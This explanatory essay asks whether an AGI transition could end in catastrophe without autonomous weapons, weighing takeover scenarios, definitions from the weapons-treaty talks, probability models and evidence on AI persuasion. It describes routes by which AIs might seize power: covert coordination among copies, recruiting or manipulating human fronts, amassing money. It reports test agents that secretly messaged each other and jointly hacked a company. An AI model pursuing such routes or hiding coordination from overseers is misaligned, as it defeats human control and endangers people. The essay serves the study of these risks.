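# Whether an AGI transition can go badly without autonomous weapons

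## The claim and the terms it turns on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Many researchers who worry about AGI claim that its arrival could end in catastrophe even if no AI ever commanded a weapon that picks its own targets. They reject the picture, common in films and newspaper illustrations, of armed robots turning on the people who built them. Others hold that weapons that pick their own targets would make a catastrophe more likely or more severe. Whether the two positions conflict depends a good deal on which catastrophe and which weapons one has in mind.

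Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace the fear of machines taking over to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold "supremacy over the world", and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that people should expect intelligent machines to "take control". They think Hollywood has misrepresented scholars' worries by dwelling on conscious machines that decide to destroy humanity.

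The Future of Life Institute argues in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* that a superhuman intelligence with the wrong goals "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". It describes an AI that could outsmart financial markets, out-invent human researchers, manipulate leaders, pay people who don't know they are working for it, and develop weapons that people cannot understand. The claim is therefore only that the AI does not need a robot army to begin with, and weapons may well play a part in the disaster.

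A US congressman defended light regulation by saying that the dangers of AI "do not include an army of evil robots". In *Domination*, Matthew Butterick agrees that such an army is outlandish, because an AI with a war to fight would have simpler and cheaper methods than manufacturing humanoid soldiers. He calls the assumption that it would build them the Skynet fallacy, after the hostile computer system in the Terminator films. But the cheaper methods may still involve weapons. The essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, named after the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, rejects both the film version and the need for exotic technology. It argues that fairly ordinary drones, cyberweapons, bioweapons and robots would be enough for a coup against humanity if AI strategists directed them.

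These arguments are all about what a capable system could do, and nobody has observed the outcome they describe. Vold and Harris think the case for expecting events that would end or cripple humanity has to be theoretical, because such events have no precedent.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at almost all intellectual work. This is a much higher bar than AGI, so an argument that holds for a superintelligence may fail for an AI that is only as good as a competent professional. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It need not be conscious or malevolent. The Future of Life Institute compares its effect on humanity to that of builders of a hydroelectric dam who flood an anthill without hating ants. The AGI transition is the period in which people build AGI, it spreads, and it changes who or what holds power.

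Vold and Harris set out the argument that links these terms. It assumes that someone can build an AI with a decisive strategic advantage over human intelligence. People may be unable to control such an AI. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so those goals may clash with human values. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to pursue certain subgoals, some of them harmful to human interests. So an AI that threatens humanity's existence is possible.

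No premise in this argument mentions a weapon. Vold and Harris treat the weaponization of AI and an AI arms race as two separate arguments. They use "decisive strategic advantage" to mean ability well above the human level in relevant domains, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom, from whom they borrow the phrase, means a technological lead big enough for complete world domination. An AI could have that ability without that lead, and the disagreement about weapons is largely about how it would get from one to the other.

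### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is a physical weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. As A News explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), such a weapon need not look like a robot soldier or use AI. Its distinguishing feature is that its operator may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. An autonomous weapon could run on software far too simple to count as AGI, and the Future of Life Institute, in *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, puts these weapons in the same broad family as search algorithms. An AGI could also exist without any weapons.

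Diplomats have argued for more than a decade over how to define autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The draft characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) by the convention's expert group, in the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), covers any integrated combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a human operator set the parameters of its targets, or if someone can use it only to damage objects or injure people.

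The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Another United Nations transcript clarifies a point that had puzzled delegates. A system falls under the characterization if personnel specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects within that class to attack. It is a different case if the personnel have picked out a particular formation themselves. The distinction matters because almost every autonomous weapon operates under some human instruction.

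A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition as long as a person chooses the target and decides to fire. It may look identical to an autonomous weapon, and A News notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in an attack. This is a reason for some caution about the "growing reports" of autonomous weapons on the battlefield that Human Rights Watch mentions in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

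Cyber tools are harder to separate from autonomous weapons. A program that attacks computer networks may also choose its targets without human approval, but it has no physical armament. A pathogen needs no operator after its release, but it has no sensors or target profile and spreads wherever it finds hosts. The categories can still combine, since a small autonomous drone could carry a biological payload.

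Military decision software advises people, who then order or carry out the attack. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) describes two examples, Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli army has used to help identify alleged targets in the Gaza Strip. These systems generate lists of people and objectives, and the Romanian outlet warns against automatically equating them with weapons that decide and strike on their own. It also reports a concern that operators may come to approve the systems' recommendations by reflex. A person would still be involved, but it is doubtful how much that person would decide.

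Anthony Aguirre, now executive director of the Future of Life Institute, drew the boundary in much the same place in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). He splits off cyberweapons, including AI-powered ones, as an important but distinct issue. He also sets aside military AI that only augments human decisions, from strategy to target identification. That leaves systems with both some form of AI and physical armaments, which he sorts by what they attack:

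- Anti-personnel weapons attack people. Aguirre concentrates on the lethal ones, though he remarks that turning a nonlethal system into a lethal one might take little more than running the same software on different hardware.
- Force-on-force weapons attack crewed vehicles and military installations. He finds these less worrying in themselves, because their targets are much more likely to be legitimate military ones.
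- Some systems attack other autonomous weapons. Automated anti-missile defences belong here, and nobody to his knowledge wants to ban the ones on ships. A very effective shield against ballistic missiles would be another matter, since it could upset nuclear deterrence.

The classification is useful because it rules out the common mistake of treating everything military that involves AI as an autonomous weapon. If cyberweapons do not count as autonomous weapons, then an AI that wrecks a country's power grid with malicious code has caused a disaster without autonomous weapons. Someone who counts every destructive tool as a weapon would say the same disaster involved weapons. Some of the apparent disagreement about whether an AI "needs weapons" is probably about what the word "weapon" covers.

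### Four bad outcomes

A transition goes badly if it ends in human extinction, permanent loss of human control, seizure of power by a few people, or mass death. This list is broader than the usual notion of existential risk. Vold and Harris report that most definitions of existential risk cover extinction and other outcomes that permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. A disaster that killed much of humanity but left the rest able to recover would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

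*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a concrete extinction scenario in which an AI attacks with many genetically modified biological agents, delivers them by drone, strikes hardened bunkers with nuclear weapons and uses drone swarms to make sure that nobody survives. The scenario combines these methods because a threat that causes extinction directly has to reach everyone, as Vold and Harris stress, and any one method would probably leave survivors somewhere.

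Permanent loss of control could happen far more quietly. The Future of Life Institute imagines a superintelligent and extremely rich AI that pays or manipulates large numbers of people into serving it unwittingly, even if building robots were physically impossible. If people came to depend on the arrangement, or never noticed it, they might become unable to end it, even though no one had fired a shot. In MIT Media Lab's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?*, MIT technologist Pat Pataranutaporn says he thinks AI that seems friendly and subtly manipulates behaviour is more dangerous than the Terminator type, whose evil intent is obvious.

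A few people could seize power even if no AI is misaligned. An unnamed commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked readers to picture a head of state who loses an election but keeps the launch codes for an "invincible robot army". In this scenario, human soldiers and bodyguards would refuse to defend the leader and would escort him or her out of the building, but they would be helpless against the robots.

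Finally, an attack on the systems that keep a population alive could cause mass death. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) discusses military software agents as a danger of this kind. If such agents shut down electricity and water across a continent for long enough, a great many people could die, though most of humanity would survive.

The four outcomes depend on autonomous weapons to very different degrees, so a single yes or no would leave out most of what is in dispute. The defeated leader's plan fails without them, unless the leader can find human troops who obey just as reliably. The manipulative AI and the cyber agents don't need them. In the extinction scenario, autonomous weapons kill the people who survive disease and nuclear weapons, and it is not obvious whether something else could do this instead.

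### Where the dispute began

In August 2017 Elon Musk and more than 100 experts asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Kyle Bogosian replied on the Effective Altruism Forum with *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*. He wanted to persuade people worried about AI risk to stay out of the campaign. Most of the post deals with the morality of killing by machine, the frequency of war, escalation and arms races. He turns only towards the end to the fear that an unfriendly advanced AI could hack autonomous weapons and use them for its own ends.

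His main reply is that a very advanced AI would have many tools for capturing the world's resources, including social manipulation, hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, robots it builds itself, and methods beyond current human knowledge. He adds that human precautions would probably not contain a superintelligent agent. Making the world less vulnerable to one is not a common safety strategy, he says, because researchers assume little could stop it once it got onto the internet. Removing autonomous weapons would therefore gain almost nothing.

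He also argues that a machine that reasons as well as the soldier it replaced should be about as suspicious of strange and apparently unlawful orders. In the near term, he adds, autonomy need not make weapons less secure than other technology. Anyone who could change the coordinates in a satellite-guided bomb could already kill many civilians, but this rarely happens because militaries protect their equipment well.

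The passage is short and supports less than it seems to. One item on the list, building its own robots, might well mean building armed ones, which would give the AI autonomous weapons after all. Bogosian has shown at most that the AI would not need such weapons to exist already. The point about suspicious machines assumes weapons with general intelligence, but the definition also covers quite simple ones. A commenter raised a similar objection, suggesting that many narrow machines could together do the work of soldiers without any one of them having general intelligence or a conscience. The "many tools" reply is about superintelligence and the reply about guided bombs is about present technology, so an AGI that is dangerous but still fallible gets little attention. One might expect such a system during much of a transition, and a ready-made arsenal could make a real difference to it.

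In 2019, Bogosian returned to the subject in a longer post. He kept the passage on hacking almost unchanged, but he now thought critics should worry most about who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle.

In November 2020, Aguirre wrote a post for the same community, which he thought was too sceptical about the importance of autonomous weapons. He gave three reasons for concern: governing these weapons would be practice for governing AGI, some of them could become cheap weapons of mass destruction, and they would make major war more likely. The dangers he describes come mostly from states, terrorists and accidents, and his three reasons do not include a hostile AI seizing the weapons. He was not answering Bogosian; he explained in the comments that he had seen the earlier posts only after writing his own, and that his emphasis differed from theirs, mainly on mass destruction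 and on escalation into war between great powers.

The "many tools" passage is about whether a lack of autonomous weapons would stop a very advanced AI. Aguirre asks whether a world full of these weapons is more dangerous, regardless of who controls them. One can answer no to the first question and yes to the second without contradiction. The two men do disagree about war and about the value of campaigning for a treaty, but that disagreement doesn't depend on superintelligence.

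The vocabulary makes the questions easy to confuse. When Human Rights Watch issued *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) with two other organizations, its deputy crisis, conflict and arms director, Verity Coyle, spoke of the "existential dangers" of these weapons. The statement lists concerns about unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability, but not about an AI takeover.

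The Future of Life Institute, Aguirre's organization, has treated the questions as separate. On one web page, it says that a misaligned superhuman AI needs only an internet connection to cause harm, and lists the development of lethal autonomous weapons as an open controversy among experts. In a later essay, featured on the institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page, Aguirre treats the AI itself as the danger, whether or not it has weapons, and urges humanity to prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence before people lose control of their future.

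## What it means to say that weapons are necessary

A necessary condition is something without which an outcome cannot happen. A risk factor makes the outcome likelier or worse, although the outcome could happen without it. A house fire cannot happen without oxygen. Frayed wiring makes a fire likelier, but plenty of houses with perfect wiring burn down. Autonomous weapons could stand in either relation to a bad transition, and people who say that an AI "needs" them may mean any of four things:

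- Impossibility: no bad transition can happen without autonomous weapons.
- Improbability: a bad transition could happen without them, but it is unlikely.
- Resistance: no bad transition can happen without them as long as people fight back.
- Eventual force: an AI or a small group could begin without armed force, but would need it at some stage to finish the job or to keep what it had gained.

### What would refute each claim

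One credible route to disaster without autonomous weapons is enough to refute the claim that an AGI transition cannot go badly without them. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, describes a candidate called the gradual takeover. Companies, governments and individuals voluntarily hand functions over to AI systems. The systems are narrow at first, but upgrades give some of them general intelligence, and eventually the systems make all the decisions. People know that this is risky, but by then they have built a great deal around the systems and benefit from the arrangement. This scenario involves no battle, so it does not require weapons. If even one in a thousand transitions could go this way, and people could not reverse the result, autonomous weapons are not necessary for a transition to go badly.

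Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out a chain of premises, each conditional on the ones before it. Developers will have strong incentives to build capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation. Building such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. Some deployed systems will seek power and do, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

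None of the premises mentions a weapon, but weapons could still be necessary, because the premises leave open how an AI would get from causing a trillion dollars of damage to disempowering humanity. Someone who thinks an AI cannot win without armed robots can accept every premise up to the damage and give the step from there to disempowerment a very low probability.

To refute the improbability claim, an opponent has to show that the weapon-free routes together carry a substantial probability, since a single route may be possible but still very unlikely. The post *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains how such probabilities combine. In a conjunctive model, the disaster requires several conditions at once, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. Sotala favours a disjunctive model, in which any one of several conditions is enough and the disaster is therefore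 at least as probable as the most probable of them. As an invented example, ten independent routes with a 2% chance each would give a total chance of about 18%.

The 18% figure assumes that the ten routes are independent. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* argues that much discussion of the subject is superficial and neglects practical questions, such as how hard it is to develop and construct novel weapons and whether an AGI could manipulate large groups of people. If AI turned out to be bad at manipulating large groups, several of the ten routes would probably fail together, and the total probability would be well below 18%. A long list of routes is therefore weak evidence that the total is high, though the critique does not show that it is low.

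The gradual takeover doesn't refute the resistance claim either, since nobody in it resists. A counterexample needs people who notice what is happening, try to stop it, and lose to an opponent that has no autonomous weapons. Another of Sotala's scenarios comes closer. Google follows a strategy AI's advice into increasingly questionable actions and becomes too powerful for society to stop, while code written by the AI quietly sabotages other people's AI projects. But a state has police and soldiers, and a company ordinarily has no force that could hold them off. The scenario is a counterexample only if someone can explain why officials could not, or would not, send the police to the data centres. A pandemic might be a better counterexample, since nobody can fight a pathogen with guns, though vaccines and quarantine are also forms of resistance.

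The claim that force will eventually be needed covers the whole course of events. The Future of Life Institute's remark that a superhuman intelligence needs merely an internet connection is mostly about where the AI starts, so someone can accept it and still expect shooting later. To refute the claim, an opponent has to show how an AI or its users could gain power without force and then keep it without force from people who want it back. (An AI might also need people to keep power stations running, but that is a need for labour.) Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that an AI would need autonomous weapons, because ordinary soldiers and police could supply the force.

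### How much depends on the word "weapon"

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger use the broadest definition in this literature. They redefine militarization as the "creation of instruments able to kill the opponent or change his will without negotiations", together with strategic postures designed to win a contest for global domination. Following Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, they define war by its effect on the opponent's will and existence. Hardware is incidental on this view. They point out that people could use typical military hardware to fight fires on oil rigs, and they count fake news and cyberattacks as instruments of war. Their list of what an AI might do to stop rival research teams includes erasing hard drives and making late-night calls to intimidate researchers.

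A takeover means imposing an outcome on people who have not agreed to it. If every instrument for doing so counts as a weapon, the claim that weapons are necessary is almost true by definition, but nobody can learn anything about drones from it. It is only almost true because people consent to each step in the gradual takeover, and because an accident could kill millions of people without anyone trying to change their will.

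Turchin and Denkenberger use military terms broadly because they object to the usual, narrower sense. Most writers, they say, would not call a superintelligence's victory military if it caused no visible harm and involved no typical military hardware, even though the victims would lose all influence over the future. When they argue that AIs with very different goals would all have reason to arm themselves, they mean "arm" in this broad sense. They say they are not discussing robots controlled by narrow AI, and they suggest that lethal autonomous weapons may be the safest part of military AI. So their work is not evidence that a disaster requires autonomous weapons, although it could easily be misread that way.

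Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025), by contrast, consider only lethal autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. The claim that disaster requires a weapon from a given class is stronger when the class is narrower. An AI that took power with weapons that picked their targets by simple fixed rules would have used autonomous weapons, but not the kind that Simmons-Edler and colleagues study. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* classes AGI as a non-kinetic innovation and autonomous warfighting and munitions as kinetic ones, along with nuclear fission. That division leaves open whether an AGI needs weapons, whereas Turchin and Denkenberger's definition already counts an AGI's ability to hack as a weapon.

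Four cases show where the definitions come apart.

| Case | Autonomous weapon? | Weapon in the ordinary sense? | Weapon in Turchin and Denkenberger's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered virus released to kill people | No | Yes | Yes |
| A power grid that an AI hijacks | No | Only if malicious code counts | Yes |
| Soldiers who obey forged orders | No | Yes, the ones they carry | Yes |
| A factory robot that an AI turns on the staff | Depends on whether design or use makes a weapon | Same difficulty | Yes |

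If an AI killed most of humanity with a virus, that would show that a disaster doesn't require autonomous weapons, though the AI would still have used a weapon.

An AI that hijacked the power grid might be able to change a government's decisions just by threatening a blackout in January, without damaging anything. In Turchin and Denkenberger's sense, the grid would be a weapon as soon as the AI controlled it, even while it kept delivering electricity as usual.

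An AI has weapons access if it effectively commands weapons, even through people who obey it, so forged orders would give it access. The weapons would not be autonomous, because soldiers would still choose whom to shoot. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* observes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening, so a forger might not have to deceive a whole army. The paper makes this point about robot forces, whether newly built or hacked after a military has deployed them, but it also applies to human soldiers, who carried out the historical coups. Forgery has a weakness, though, because an officer, unlike a hacked robot, may telephone headquarters to check the order.

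The factory robot is the hardest case. The definition in the EA Forum's *Autonomous weapon* entry begins with "a weapon system", and an industrial robot is not designed as a weapon. But if an AI used the robot's cameras to find the workers trying to switch it off, and then crushed them, the robot would in practice have selected and attacked targets. If that use makes it a weapon, a world without autonomous weapons could have very few capable robots. If only design counts, warehouse robots could massacre people in a world that has no autonomous weapons.

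How we define a weapon has practical consequences. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that a computer virus with some narrow AI could cause human extinction if it attacked billions of sophisticated robots with a large degree of autonomy. A ban on purpose-built weapons would not cover those robots. It still seems better to define weapons by their design, since that is what a treaty could realistically regulate, and to admit that a world without autonomous weapons could still contain dangerous machines.

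### The claim in numbers

A formula makes it easier to keep "necessary" and "harmful" apart. Let q be the chance that autonomous forces become available to an AI or its users. Let p1 be the chance of a bad transition if they do, and p0 the chance if they don't. The total risk is

R = q·p1 + (1 − q)·p0

The impossibility claim is that p0 = 0. The second term then disappears, and since p1 cannot exceed 1, the total risk cannot exceed q. Someone who thinks autonomous weapons are strictly necessary and gives them a 5% chance of becoming available cannot consistently put the risk of a bad transition above 5%. The improbability claim is that p0 is small but greater than zero. Calling the weapons a risk factor, in the sense that they make disaster more likely, means that p1 is greater than p0, whatever p0 is. The resistance claim is narrower than the impossibility claim because it sets p0 at zero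 only for transitions in which people fight back.

As an example with invented numbers, let q = 0.5, p1 = 0.15 and p0 = 0.10. The total risk is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.125, or 12.5%. Removing autonomous forces from the world sets q to zero and lowers the risk to 10%. Four-fifths of the risk remains, so the weapons are not necessary for a catastrophe in this example. But a measure that cut the risk by 2.5 percentage points would still be very valuable.

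The reduction equals q·(p1 − p0). If p0 were 0 and the other numbers stayed the same, the total would be only 7.5%, and removing the weapons would eliminate all of it. If p1 and p0 were both 0.10, removing the weapons would not change the total. So someone who denies that autonomous weapons are necessary can still have a good reason to want a ban, and accepting that they make things worse is compatible with thinking that most safety work should go elsewhere.

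A single pair of numbers also combines bad outcomes that may depend on weapons to very different degrees. For the defeated leader with a robot army, p0 may be close to zero, while for the manipulative AI, p0 and p1 may be nearly equal. Someone who thinks mainly about coups and someone who thinks mainly about misaligned AI could therefore give very different answers even if they agree about both cases.

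### Why arms races confound the comparison

People can only estimate p1 and p0 by imagining a world with autonomous forces and a world without them, and the two worlds will probably differ in other ways. States build such forces partly because they fear one another, and the same fear may lead them to hurry the development of AGI. Aguirre makes this connection in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, warning that countries or companies afraid of coming second tend to neglect safety. The world with the weapons would then be more dangerous even if the weapons themselves had no effect.

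Another invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose that half of all possible worlds contain an intense AI race, and that the chance of a bad transition is 16% with a race and 8% without one, whether or not autonomous weapons exist. The weapons appear in three-quarters of the racing worlds and one-quarter of the others. The chance of a bad transition is then 0.75 × 16% + 0.25 × 8% = 14% in worlds with the weapons and 0.25 × 16% + 0.75 × 8% = 10% in worlds without them. An observer who compared the two groups would attribute four percentage points of risk to the weapons, but a treaty that removed the weapons and left the race alone would not reduce the risk at all.

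The correction is complicated because a race in autonomous weapons might itself speed up the race to AGI. The weapons would then cause the extra risk, and subtracting it would understate their danger. In *On AI Weapons*, Bogosian, posting as kbog, concedes against his own side that developing autonomous weapons could lead to an arms race that would probably raise the risk of misaligned AGI. He adds that, as far as anyone could tell when he wrote, no military was at the cutting edge of AI and the top research was in universities and technology companies. Turchin and Denkenberger likewise described the main AI race as commercial. To the extent that they were right, the AI race would have gone on without the weapons.

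An error in the other direction is also possible. Bogosian expects militaries to hold their AI to higher standards of verification and safety than usual, because that AI may kill people. If those standards spread to civilian AI, a world with autonomous weapons might look safer than the weapons alone would make it.

For a decision about limiting autonomous weapons, p0 must mean the chance of disaster in the same world with the weapons removed but its rivalries still in place. That world is harder to imagine than a peaceful one that never wanted the weapons, and people who picture the peaceful one instead probably estimate p0 too low.

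### The capability threshold

So far p1 and p0 have been single numbers, but they also depend on how capable the AI is. The capability threshold is the level of ability an AI would need to succeed at a takeover in given circumstances. Ready-made autonomous forces lower the threshold, since an AI that commands an army can succeed with less ingenuity. Suppose, on an invented scale, that an AI needs an ability of 60 to take over with such forces and 80 without them. An AI at 50 fails either way, and an AI at 90 succeeds either way. The weapons are necessary only for an AI between 60 and 80.

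Sotala argues that an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent in every domain, if it were good enough at a few crucial capabilities such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation. How good it would have to be depends partly on the defences it meets. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter that his post summarizes, he expects that such capabilities could emerge anywhere between near-term narrow AI and superintelligence.

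The lines also depend on the outcome. Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage" as a level of capability that is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning ten million or more deaths. This is a lower level than the decisive strategic advantage that would allow world domination, and an AI could reach it with no prospect of ruling the world. He also notes that someone with ordinary human intelligence could start a world war if they were authorized to control a nuclear power's arsenal. Access to the right weapons can therefore lower the ability needed to cause mass death to the human level, and the weapons in his example are not autonomous.

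Turchin and Denkenberger give the fullest account of why a weaker AI might depend more on weapons. They call an AI "young" when it is more capable than most people but not yet superintelligent. They expect such an AI to be short of time and to prefer simple, brutal plans because these take less computation to work out. It might provoke a nuclear war, make a fairly simple biological weapon or release a computer virus that affects existing robots. But an AI that could produce its own advanced nanotechnology could probably dominate the world without killing anyone.

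This supports the idea that weaker AIs need cruder means, but it is less evidence that they need autonomous weapons. Of the three plans for a young AI, only the attack on existing robots relies on autonomous machines, and those machines need not be weapons. Autonomous weapons may therefore make the difference over a narrower range of AI capability than weapons in general do.

How much the band matters depends on how long AI systems spend in it and whether they act while there. If an AI improved itself from 50 to 90 in a few days, the state of the world's drone fleets would hardly matter. If the same improvement took ten years, many systems of middling ability would exist at the same time. Turchin and Denkenberger expect a slow take-off to produce several AIs of similar power, which would have to invest more in destructive hardware and less in subtle ways of changing people's minds. Sotala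 adds that an AI with rivals may attempt an early takeover at poor odds if it expects waiting to make its odds worse.

Bogosian's "many tools" reply is fairly convincing above the upper line, but not between the two lines. People who expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly will tend to think autonomous weapons are irrelevant to takeover, while people who expect years of fallible AGI will tend to think they are important. The two groups may agree entirely about what the weapons can do and disagree only about which kind of AI will come first.

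## Taking power through computers, money and people

An AI with nothing but software has roughly the powers of a person who works from home. It can write, calculate, send messages, move money and break into other computers. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy at the time, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that this could be enough to overpower humanity. He used "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He set aside why AIs would want to do this and asked only whether they would win if people kept building AIs that, for some odd reason, worked together to overthrow humanity.

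Older versions of the argument depended on superintelligence. Karnofsky thinks that AIs with ordinary human abilities could take power if there were enough of them. They would also need to be willing to act together, and to have money, human helpers, and computers that nobody can switch off, all at the same time. He suggests more than one way to get most of these, but the plan could fail if any one of them is missing.

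### The number of copies

Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever trains the first human-level AI will therefore have enough hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky works from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who tried to forecast how much computing power such an AI would need. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy uses 10¹⁴ operations per second. The hardware could then supply

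10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

of work, or about 300 million copies running for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, reserves included, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware, so Karnofsky thinks their number could reach billions.

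The estimate is one number divided by another, so an error in either changes the result by the same factor. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. At her figure, the same hardware would run 30 million copies, which is still a very large workforce. He says that using her central estimates throughout would strengthen his case but make the AI arrive later. Commenters asked whether a company that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run any copies. He replied that it could probably raise the same amount again once it had shown that the model worked.

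How much such a population could accomplish is less certain. According to the forum critique of takeover scenarios, a reply to Karnofsky, Cotra and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without any clear acceleration in scientific or economic progress. Institutions, instruments and data may hold research back more than a shortage of clever people does. A commenter replied that AIs would think and communicate much faster than humans, so ideas would accumulate faster too. That may well be true of mathematics and software, but faster thinking helps less when an experiment takes a month to run.

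### Acting together

Several companies and governments will have advanced AIs, which might keep each other in check. Karnofsky accepts this as a reasonable answer to many horror stories, but he doesn't think it works if the AIs collectively have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them. The outcome then depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

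This assumes that the AI systems would cooperate with each other. One commenter said that even a very small difference between the goals of two powerful systems might stop them from cooperating. Karnofsky replied that this was unclear, but that developers may well build all such systems by very similar processes, which could make the systems more like each other than like people. If he is wrong, the AIs that defend companies and governments stay on the human side, and comparing the number of AIs with the number of humans no longer makes sense.

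Some evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out*, agents had left each other messages for months without anyone noticing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

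So agents can find one another and cooperate even when their developer intends to keep them apart. But these agents came from one company and were in the same evaluation, and about 500 of them did not join the attack. Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs from rival companies cooperating against the people they work for, which is much harder.

### Money

Karnofsky expects some of the AI copies to be as capable as highly paid scientists, software engineers and traders. Together, the copies might create a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. Money is important in his argument because it buys hardware to run more copies, which then earn more money.

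The forum critique replies that governments can freeze assets and obstruct transfers. An AI with its own territory would avoid this but would face blockade and sanctions. Even Vladimir Putin, who controls a state, has had trouble imposing his will. A participant in *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, predicted that if one AI trader came to dominate finance, the world would permanently shut its stock markets rather than tolerate it.

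These replies work only if people know whose money it is. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a 2014 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, drew comments about an AI that grows rich through a legitimate company. One commenter questioned whether an AI chief executive would control the firm, since it could negotiate a merger but could not tell scientists to mass-produce nerve gas. Another thought that an AI running a company like Google could buy robot manufacturers without explaining itself, and that onlookers would invent plausible reasons for the purchases. Both points seem right. An AI in this position could probably gain a lot of power through purchases that look like ordinary business, but would probably run into trouble when it needed something plainly criminal.

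There is little direct evidence on this premise. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes research suggesting that OpenAI's agents may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange in September 2026. Even if they did, the attack would not show that AI agents can build a growing fortune that no authority can freeze.

### Recruiting and deceiving people

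Karnofsky argues that AIs could take power without having bodies, because they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. He compares them to a huge and rapidly growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. Most people would worry about such a population even though its members could not set foot on Earth.

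In his account, AIs could recruit people through manipulation, blackmail, threats, or sincere promises to treat them well after the takeover. A human helper could then rent servers or buy property for them. Because the official owner would be human, the authorities might find it very hard to see the danger.

According to the forum critique, an AI probably couldn't command much loyalty. Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler gained their followers through personal presence, oratory and accomplishments, which an AI that communicates by text or video would struggle to match. A human front man could supply these qualities, but the AI would then depend on him. According to the critique, it is also unclear how an AI would learn to manipulate people, since the skill isn't easy to train and doesn't obviously come with general problem-solving ability.

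Later evidence goes against the critique on this last point, at least for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders were general-purpose models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

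| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points above the control group | The AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place, but this did not make them significantly more persuasive.

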